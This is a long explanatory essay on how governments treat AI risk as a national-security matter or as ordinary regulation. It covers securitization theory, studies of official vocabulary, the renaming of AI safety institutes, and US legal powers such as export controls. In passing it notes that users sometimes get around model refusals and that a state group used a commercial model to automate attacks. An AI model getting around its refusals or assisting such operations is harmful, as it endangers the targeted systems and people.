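# National Security and Ordinary Regulation in AI Policy

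## What is the difference between a security measure and ordinary regulation?

Governments can treat the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, or they can regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft. The national security approach gives decisions to the executive, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and permits secrecy and haste. Ordinary regulation relies on laws and standards that anyone can read, comment on and challenge in court. Governments can respond to the same danger either way, and in practice they mix the two approaches.

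Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify therefore changes as the technology improves. In 2019 the American company OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, out of concern that people might use such systems for disinformation, but GPT-2 would no longer count as a frontier model today.

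Frontier models are hard to place under one kind of policy because they are dual-use, meaning that the same model can serve both civilian and military ends. A model that can find flaws in software can help both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, gives examples of both. The AI company Anthropic runs a program, Project Glasswing, that gives defenders access to a powerful model to fix their own systems. Anthropic also reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes find ways around the refusals. A defense ministry and a consumer regulator can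 therefore both claim responsibility for the same product, with some justification.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists use the word securitization for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security matter that justifies special treatment. The idea took shape in Copenhagen as the Cold War ended, and *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) gave it its standard form. An actor, usually a leader or an official, claims that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, called the referent object. This is most often the state, though it can be humanity as a whole, in which case scholars speak of macrosecuritization. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor gains room to take exceptional measures, meaning steps outside normal political procedure.

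*Securitization Theory*, an introductory chapter by Baele and Thomson, treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a textbook case of securitization. In March 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, declared France to be "at war". Macron was the actor, the virus was the threat, the nation was the referent object and the French public was the audience. The exceptional measures were the kind many countries adopted that spring, such as curfews and lockdowns. Such claims can also fail, or never be made. Sweden's leaders, facing the same virus, mostly avoided the language of war.

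The scheme can't be used to judge whether a danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, state that calling an issue securitized means that someone portrayed it persuasively as a threat to survival, and that the portrayal may be true or false. Whether advanced AI endangers a country is therefore a separate question from whether officials have convinced people that it does. Someone may think AI could kill millions and still oppose handling it through secret orders, or may think the danger is slight and still observe that governments have begun to handle it that way.

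In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who does so claims a special right to use whatever means will stop the problem. Wæver even wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". Later scholars thought this too simple. They gave the audience a more active role, and they pointed out that fences, shared databases and new agencies can turn an issue into a security matter without any major speech.

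Baele and Thomson report complaints that the theory is applied too broadly and that scholars who use it rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analyze. It has also had far more influence in Europe than in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The theory's vocabulary is more useful for describing what governments do than for predicting it.

### Threats, risks and ordinary policy

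The 1998 scheme fits a declaration of war better than a flood-defense budget, though both concern security. To address this, *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes a threat, which is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy with a plan, from a risk, which is a condition that makes harm possible. For AI and biological weapons, a terrorist cell trying to grow a virus would be a threat. A widely available model with expert knowledge of virology, in a world where some laboratories sell genetic material without checking the buyer, would be a risk. A government stops the threat by finding the cell, but it reduces the risk by changing those conditions, which is work with no natural end.

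Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells extend this distinction into a three-way comparison, adapted from a 2024 framework by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The added category is ordinary policymaking, which does not involve security.

| | Threat-based approach | Risk-based approach | Ordinary policymaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure, adjust and manage |
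| Aim | Defend against an outside danger | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit overall, through trade-offs with other goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise with other goals |

The approaches also bring in different people and tools. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) associates threats with soldiers, police and surveillance, and risks with risk scientists, insurers and statistical models. Flood protection in the Netherlands, the country they studied, is an example of a mature risk-based policy. It has its own law, its own commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032, all of which continue whether or not a river is rising. Mees and Surian found no similar treatment of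 heat and drought, although these come from the same changing climate. A country's history with a hazard seems to shape its policy at least as much as the size of the hazard does.

Scholars disagree about where the risk-based approach belongs. Corry holds that it is distinct from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. Mees and Surian treat it as a milder form of the threat-based approach, on the same continuum. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a scale from ordinary policymaking, such as education policy, to the classic emergency, with degrees of risk thinking in between. If Corry is right, a government can take precautions against AI without moving closer to emergency rule. If the approaches lie on a continuum, each precaution is a small step toward emergency rule, and someone should monitor how far the government has gone.

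### One dangerous model, three responses

Suppose that a few weeks before a planned release, a developer's tests suggest that its new model could guide a person with modest training through making a biological weapon. People on every side of the debate have this kind of danger in mind.

When a government sees a threat from an AI model, a security agency secretly orders the developer to withhold the model, limit it to cleared staff and not disclose the reason. This can happen within a day. The secrecy is useful because would-be attackers could learn from public test results which model to steal and what to ask it. But it also prevents outside biologists from checking whether the tests measured a dangerous skill or only textbook knowledge. A vaccine researcher who was counting on the model loses it without explanation. A rival developer, unaware of the problem, may release an equally capable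 model the next month.

Under a risk-based response, the government requires every developer of sufficiently capable models to test for biological misuse and to add safeguards well before the point of danger. The requirement does not depend on any particular attacker or on this particular model. If experts think that a model could seriously help an attacker once it scores 60 on some test, the duty might begin at 40, because tests miss things and experts make mistakes. The gap is a safety margin, like the one engineers allow when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect. Developers must also keep monitoring and retesting their models after release. The drawback is that developers have to add safeguards to some harmless models that did not need them.

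Under ordinary policymaking, a regulator publishes a draft rule and invites comment from anyone, including companies, virologists and patients' groups. It weighs the expected harm from misuse against the medicines that researchers might find with the model and the cost to small firms. The final rule might give full answers on virology to verified laboratories and restrict them for everybody else. It might also permit open release, if the evidence of danger is weak and the benefits are large. A company or citizen who thinks the regulator got it wrong can go to court. Once officials have described the model as a threat to the nation's survival, open release is nearly impossible, because nobody would risk the nation's survival for new medicines.

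A government could also use all three in turn, starting with the secret order to gain time, then the safety margin as a stopgap, and finally the published rule as the lasting arrangement. Scholars call the return from exceptional treatment to ordinary policymaking desecuritization. Buzan and his co-authors described it as a shift "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining processes" of politics, and they thought it the best option in the long run. Some details can stay secret after this shift. In the example, the regulator could publish the threshold and the procedure but not the test questions.

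Existing rules differ in whether their criteria are public. The European Union's AI Act sets out in published articles when its AI Office may demand information from developers and evaluate their models. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of models that cross a classified threshold. RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria under the American arrangement, but it does not object to governments examining models.

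### The dangers of each approach

The oldest worry about the threat-based approach is abuse of power. Wæver observed that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and he saw no easy way to stop them from doing so for selfish ends. Exceptional measures also remove some of the checks that would expose a false claim of a threat.

The approach also crowds out other goals by design. If a danger could end the state, it comes before every other question, because the other questions no longer arise without the state. Baele and Thomson cite the political scientist Stefan Elbe, who found that treating HIV/AIDS as a security problem raised awareness and brought in money. But it also favored national responses over international cooperation and shifted work from civil society toward military and intelligence bodies with the power to override patients' civil liberties.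 RUSI sees a similar risk in AI, where attention to what the most advanced models can do may draw effort away from dull but effective protections such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing.

Security measures may still be justified despite these drawbacks. Some scholars think critics have exaggerated the drawbacks, and argue that a genuine emergency may require securitization. Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitization would be morally right. The secret order in the example is easiest to defend if the danger is close and a public process would take too long. If the government cannot show both, at least to someone independent who can see the evidence, people have only its word that the order is justified.

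Precaution has a different failing in that it never ends. Mees and Surian quote an earlier study's description of climate risk as "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". No surrender or arrest can end the risk, so the monitoring continues and tends to spread. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen compared an American system for detecting computer intrusions with parts of Prevent, Britain's counter-terrorism program. They describe calculating and profiling risk as the default way of governing security, one that itself produces "subjects of insecurity".

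Risk management can also remove political debate from questions that deserve it. Barquet and colleagues used planning documents and interviews with officials and other experts to study how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. The cities used different methods, but in all of them technical risk management sidelined wider social questions. The researchers also thought that the lack of urgency might hold back bolder plans. This is only an analogy for AI, because flooding is a very different problem and four cities are a small sample. But an AI regulator could similarly measure biological risk with great care and never ask who should be building such models.

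Ordinary policymaking is slow. Drafting, consultation, a vote and a court challenge can together take years, while AI developers release new models every few months. In the example, the model might be obsolete before the rule meant for it came into force. Climate policy has also been slow. Mees and Surian note that strict measures remain uncommon despite growing awareness of the danger, and some advocates of climate action have turned to the language of security for that reason.

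Ordinary regulation is also open to capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture is a likely risk in AI because the developers hold the models, the test results and many of the people who understand them. Any citizen can comment in a public consultation, but a large company has the resources to comment on every line. Making the decision in secret does not remove the problem, though the government may then be the one influencing the companies. RUSI points out that early access arrangements can win a company government contracts and an edge over its rivals. It also warns that without a shared standard each company has to bargain with the government alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the company sells.

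## How do governments talk about AI risk, and does it shape what they do?

Governments often keep their reasons for security measures secret, but their speeches, orders and reports are public. Researchers have therefore compared the wording of official documents to learn whether a government treats AI as a threat, a risk or an ordinary policy problem. They have found clear differences between institutions and between countries, but it is much harder to show that the wording leads to particular measures.

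### The vocabulary of American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They added statements by scientists and research groups, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. Each text had to come through an established channel, from someone with the authority or expertise to influence public debate.

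They then tagged passages with thirty labels, such as "risk", "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization". Most of the labels came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They took named enemies and urgent calls to action as signs of the threat-based approach, and underlying causes, everyday dangers and familiar kinds of regulation as signs of the risk-based approach.

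"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135; "threat" had 383. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" is only about three times as common as "threat" overall but appeared with "regulation" about nine times as often, so overall frequency doesn't fully explain the gap. American writers on AI seem to use the language of risk when they discuss rules.

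The sharpest contrast is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" accounts for 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" accounts for 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in the report.

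They don't regard the Biden order as ordinary policymaking, because it singles AI out for special treatment and cites dangers to national security. They found only two texts with no security framing, one of them a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development. Most of the scientists' texts presented humanity, rather than the United States, as needing protection. An exception was a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who described the United States and the "free world" as under threat from rivals such as China.

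### Mandate or politics?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for the contrast. The first is the mandate of the institution. A national security commission is charged with looking for adversaries, while a White House order has to give civilian agencies something to administer. The second is the politics of the administration. Most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, and the risk-based ones were more common under Biden. The researchers call the second explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI was closer to the language of risk.

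Comparing the two documents can't settle the question, because they have different kinds of author, come from different presidencies and serve different purposes. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, was also released between the two.

Some of the contrast may reflect the subject officials assigned rather than how the writers saw AI. In another document in the sample, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, "militarization" made up 43.7% of codings, four times the share in the commission's report. The service is Congress's nonpartisan research staff and has no defense mission. But its report was called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and anyone writing on that subject, which was also the commission's, will use military words.

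The coding also requires judgment. The Biden order refers to "pressing security risks" in biotechnology and cybersecurity, a phrase that a reader could reasonably tag as security, risk or both. The article gives no figure for how often independent coders would have agreed.

### The same words in three jurisdictions

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) used a computer program instead of hand coding to analyze official EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The program moved a 15-word window along each text, treating set phrases such as "high risk" as one word, and recorded which terms appeared together in the window.

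Common words will often meet by chance, so the researchers measured how far each pair exceeded chance. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, the score is:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

NPMI stands for normalized pointwise mutual information. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them and "health" in 50. We would expect 5 windows to contain both by chance. If 40 do, the score is about 0.65. Guo and Zhang dropped pairs with low scores but kept some links for essential words such as "AI" and "safety" when the raw counts were high enough.

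They drew the remaining links as a network and looked for its central terms. One measure of centrality counts a term's links. Another, eigenvector centrality, gives more weight to links with central terms.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Terms with the highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Synthetic content, labeling |
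| Terms closest to "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, evaluation |

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale, and a notified body is an outside organization authorized to carry one out. These terms make the European texts resemble the rules for machinery or medical devices. The American texts divide the subject among the sectors in which people use AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in the policy texts it connects technical terms such as "model" and "data" with political ones such as "society".

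Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. One treats AI as a product to certify, another as a system to make reliable, and the third as a stream of content to keep from disturbing social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it explains why governments can agree on "AI safety" at a summit and then fail to coordinate their rules.

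The US evidence is thin. "Finance" occurs six times in the US texts. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, which is how many a single occurrence produces as the moving window passes over it. The finding that American officials understand safety as an engineering property therefore appears to rest on one passage where these words appear close together. The measure worsens this problem by giving high scores to rare words that happen to appear near the word of interest.

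The European result is stronger, with "health" and "safety" appearing together in 715 windows of text. But "health and safety" is a stock phrase, and the EU's AI Act is a product law, so this vocabulary is to be expected. The network describes the law Europe adopted and can't show that an earlier way of talking produced it. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts present an ideal and that officials may act differently in practice.

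### Security arguments in Brussels and Beijing

Unlike word counts, case studies of particular governments can follow the order of events. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (Mügge, 2023) examines how security arguments entered a field that commercial concerns had dominated. Mügge uses "securitization" more loosely than Buzan and his co-authors did. In Mügge's usage, it means giving a security perspective priority over others, such as individual rights or economic gain, and does not require an emergency.

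The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, deliberately left military AI out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but security arguments still entered the debate. Within Europe, the dispute was over whether police should be exempt from a ban on facial recognition in public places. American strategists urged Europe to give up its separate approach to AI and join a US-led alliance to contain China. Mügge points out that such an alliance would change the purpose of European regulation. The EU's main source of influence is access to its large market, and it could no longer bargain freely with that access if security considerations determined who got it.

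Mügge also explains that AI is especially open to this treatment because it has so many uses that a cautious official can find a security angle in almost any of them. Officials also depend on companies to tell them what the technology can do, which gives those companies a chance to sell governments products they don't need. Writing while the AI Act was still in draft, Mügge called the contest "undecided".

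Policymakers can also adopt security language faster than they change the law. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) covers four European measures, including the Chips Act and a regulation on foreign subsidies, for which the Commission used security arguments to win over businesses that opposed state intervention. Yet securitization "outpaced formal legal change", because money was short and member states disagreed. The paper is about industrial policy in general, but the same limits would apply to ambitious AI plans.

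Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. On this account, the leadership wants effort from these groups more than their consent to exceptional measures. Zeng thinks the message appeals to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the leadership's concern for its own survival, but warns that it could push China toward an inward-looking nationalism that damages its AI industry.

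Creemers, reviewing Zeng's 2022 book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, describes how other countries responded to China's security rhetoric about AI. The United States and its allies came to treat their trade with China as a security matter too, which discouraged investors and skilled people from entering Chinese AI. The book nevertheless argues that China's AI strategy aims mostly at prosperity and that local governments carry out much of it. If so, anyone who inferred Chinese policy from the security rhetoric would have misjudged its main aim. Creemers finds the economic argument convincing but doubts that this decentralization will last, since Beijing has been centralizing digital policy.

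A later episode fits the expected sequence better, since the perceived threat came before the measures. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success alarmed Chinese leaders, who feared that China would lose ground to the United States and that the regime's ideology would be threatened. Their response, however, took the form of regulation, with rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

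### From "safety" to "security"

Two governments renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025, which gives a rough check on these claims. On February 14, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. A UK government press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

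Critics did not believe that. Technology experts complained of a pivot from safety to national security, and The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's social effects. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in the ministry would deal with bias. He kept one of AI safety's central concerns within the AI Security Institute's remit, namely that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

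Later evidence mostly supports Kyle on this point. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government offered grants of up to £200,000 for research that included human oversight and control of highly capable systems. In July 2026 the government abolished Kyle's old ministry and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The institute still defines its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". Its scope narrowed and its ties to the police and defense ministries grew closer when it was renamed, but it continued to test advanced models.

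The American change came in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", though many of the center's tasks concern security. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. It would also resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick justified the testing on security grounds, but complained in the same statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

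Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute had kept its core mission under a new name. Both are partly right, because the priorities shifted but the center stayed inside the government's standards agency and kept working through voluntary agreements with developers.

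In the American case, politics seems to explain the choice of vocabulary better than the institution's mandate does, because the president changed and the institution did not. Neither explains the British case, in which the same government renamed the same institution. Kyle may have been following Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that the British announcement closely matched the American line that week against being too risk-averse. Kyle gave another reason in his letter, a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security.

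If Kyle was right about that trend, it is harder to show that language caused policy. A year after Lutnick's announcement, the US order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government preview of powerful models. Security language may have helped lead to the order, but more dangerous models could also have led officials first to talk differently and then to act.

### Should governments drop the language of security?

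Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments move from treating AI as a threat to managing its risks, and eventually to ordinary policymaking. They argue that many proposed rules never needed a security justification. The Biden order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and medicine and aviation have had comparable duties for decades. They accept that a stricter regime, in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability, would probably need securitization first. They also admit that their plan requires trust between rival states and rules that keep up with the technology.

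This advice rests more on the known harms of emergency politics than on the word counts. The reporting duty is also an awkward example, because Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The order uses the language of risk management, but its most demanding requirement for developers relied on a security power. Britain, by contrast, put "security" in the institute's name without announcing any new legal power over developers.

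## What do security powers allow that ordinary regulation does not?

The statute a government acts under determines how fast it can move, whom it must consult and whether anyone can challenge it in court. In the United States, ordinary regulation follows a fixed public procedure, but security powers let officials skip most of it and sometimes act within a day.

### The ordinary route

An American agency can make binding rules only if Congress has given it power over the subject by statute. The *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 (APA), as published by the National Archives, then requires the agency to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its legal authority and either the proposed rule or a description of it. Anyone may then send in evidence and arguments. The agency considers them, publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and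 purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court will strike the rule down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", if it violates the Constitution, or if the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required step. Under the Supreme Court's test, quoted in *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue 2026), a rule is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. A rule on biological misuse that never considered vaccine research could fail that test. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

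Security powers appeal to presidents partly because Congress has already granted them. Ordinary regulation of frontier models is difficult from the start because it first needs a statute to authorize it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written after the June 2026 order on government previews, argues that the White House could not lawfully have made the previews mandatory without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

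### The exemption for military and foreign affairs

The APA's rulemaking steps do not apply to rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" or government contracts. An agency can also skip them for "good cause", for instance when public notice would be impracticable. None of these exemptions by itself prevents a later lawsuit.

Donohue describes two tests that courts use to decide whether a rule qualifies for the foreign affairs exemption from public procedure. Some judges ask whether the rule "clearly and directly" involves a foreign affairs function, while others ask whether public procedure would "provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". In a 1985 case on textile imports, a federal appeals court let the government impose quotas without 30 days' notice because notice would have worsened the market disruption that the quotas were meant to stop. The same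 reasoning applies to chips, since a foreign buyer who learns of a coming ban has reason to stockpile.

Donohue finds that courts have read the exemption more narrowly over time. An agency can't invoke it merely by asserting that a rule might affect negotiations. People have brought hundreds of APA cases against security agencies and have won some. In 2014, for example, a court held that the procedure for challenging a place on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government changed the procedure.

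In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, declared that controlling the movement of goods, data and technology across the border is a foreign affairs function, a category exempt from public comment requirements. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that courts would make the final decision. Agencies may also hold a comment period when they don't have to, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, urged them to do so in 1973.

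### Export controls

Export controls matter most for AI, and they don't depend on the foreign affairs exemption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers dual-use goods, software and technology. It has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers ECRA after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

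The act exempts nearly all of BIS's work from the APA, including its comment procedure and its provisions on court review (50 U.S.C. 4821). The president must instead notify two congressional committees before changing the regulations and give the reasons. Another section of the code keeps license applications and decisions from the public, although the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee can obtain them on request.

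BIS can also act against a single company. The act lets it tell a company "individually by specific notice" (U.S. Code) that an export needs a license. Officials call this an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the requirement takes effect at once, so the company must stop exporting until it gets a license. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that BIS has used such letters more often, including one in 2025 to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In June 2026 BIS applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, against Anthropic.

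BIS's other main tool is the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies and organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, criticizes BIS for telling listed companies little about why they were listed and for long delays when they ask to be removed. Moloney thinks *Loper Bright* might threaten BIS's broad reading of "national security" but expects courts to uphold that reading. The threat may be smaller still, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's section on court review, and ECRA exempts BIS from that section.

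Companies can still sue on constitutional grounds or argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, but the second argument is very hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, made that argument after BIS listed it over alleged forced labor. In 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the listing because it saw no clear violation of the statute.

### The other security powers

The Defense Production Act applies mainly within the United States. It lets the president require manufacturers to fill defense orders first, and it lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act to impose a reporting duty on developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report on training, test results, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers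 that make up a trained model).

By January 2024, the White House announced, Commerce had begun to compel these reports. BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the duty permanent, with reports due quarterly, and asked for comments. Most rules under the act require at least 30 days for comment, though officials can waive this in urgent cases. BIS had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Biden had used a security power to create the duty in months, without a new vote in Congress, and Trump ended it on his first day by revoking Biden's order.

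The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Such emergencies can last for years. When an earlier export control statute lapsed in 2001, the government used IEEPA to keep its regulations in force until 2018. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do decide what it permits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

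Procurement law lets agencies exclude a supplier that could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Under the general 2018 statute, the agency usually gives the company notice and 30 days to respond, and the company can appeal to a federal court. A separate statute for defense systems requires the Pentagon to determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If the Pentagon also limits disclosure of its reasons, the statute bars court review. These powers apply only to government purchases, though many commercial customers may also avoid a company that the Pentagon has excluded.

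Classification lets the government restrict access to information. An executive order, not a statute, sets the criteria, which require an authorized official to judge that disclosure could damage national security. The power covers information that the government owns or controls, so officials can classify their own test of a model much more easily than a company's research. Donohue traces court review of these decisions to 1974, when Congress overrode President Ford's veto of changes to the Freedom of Information Act. A judge can now check whether officials "properly classified" a requested document.

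| Power | Who decides, and on what finding | Speed | Whom it reaches | What the public sees | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule (APA and a statute on the subject) | An agency, on a public record | Months or years | Anyone the statute covers | The proposal, comments, final rule and reasons | Procedure, evidence, reasoning and legal authority |
| Export controls (ECRA, 2018) | Commerce; a security or foreign policy concern about the item, its use or its user | Same day | Exporters, and foreign holders of many items made with US technology | Regulations and the Entity List, but not licenses | Constitutional claims and clear excess of power |
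| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president or a delegated agency; a national defense need | Days for orders, months for rules | Mainly companies in the United States | Rules, but usually not companies' answers | Most agency decisions, but not the president's judgment |
| Emergency powers (IEEPA, 1977) | The president; an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | Same day | Transactions with a foreign interest | The declaration and orders | Legal authority and constitutional claims |
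| Procurement exclusion (general and defense statutes) | Agency heads; a supply-chain risk | Weeks, or days if urgent | Suppliers to the government | Often little | An appeal under the general statute; none under the defense statute if officials limit disclosure |
| Classification (executive order) | Authorized officials; likely damage from disclosure | Immediate | People who handle government information | Nothing until release | Whether officials classified the document properly |

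### AI chips: a worldwide rule and its withdrawal

BIS has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chips are a convenient target because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, few companies can make the best ones, and a chip is harder to copy than a file.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up tiers of countries with different access to chips and also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect on January 13, and companies had to comply with most of it by May 15, which was also the last day for comments.

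That day had no practical effect because, after industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months, and the old rule stayed in the regulations until then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion about which parts still applied, because some had restated older requirements.

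The confusion may have benefited Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) describes concern that their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance dated May 31, 2026 that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still needed a license wherever they operated. A bureau spokesperson said this had been the law since 2023. Officials had withdrawn the worldwide rule quickly but took another year to tell exporters clearly what still applied.

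### Selling chips to China for a share of the price

The administration also loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, if the US government received 25%. On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review, on conditions that include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must also certify that there is enough supply for American buyers and must apply safeguards against remote access by others.

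ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected the payment as an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, but the new rule requires them to stop in the United States for testing, and the tariff is due when they arrive. The government collects $25 million on a shipment worth $100 million. The tariff is based on a 1962 trade statute that lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security.

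The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether that statute permits the tariff. So many domestic uses are exempt that the tariff might apply only to chips bound for export, which would make it look like a charge for the export license. Supporters can answer that the tariff might still apply to some chips for American use and would not apply to chips made in the United States.

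A court may never settle the question. Nvidia and its competitors have the clearest reason to object to paying, but if they sued and won, the government could refuse the licenses. In January two Nvidia shareholders sued the company, not the government, and asked only for access to its records. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with the right to sue does so, Congress's response may decide what the executive can do.

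### The November 2026 rule on data centers

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting computing power from a data center in another country. BIS had long held that providing cloud computing was not subject to export controls. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces that position to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control law to remote access.

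The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed its earlier position with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule controls the chips and what their holders do with them, so BIS did not have to declare that renting out a computer is an export.

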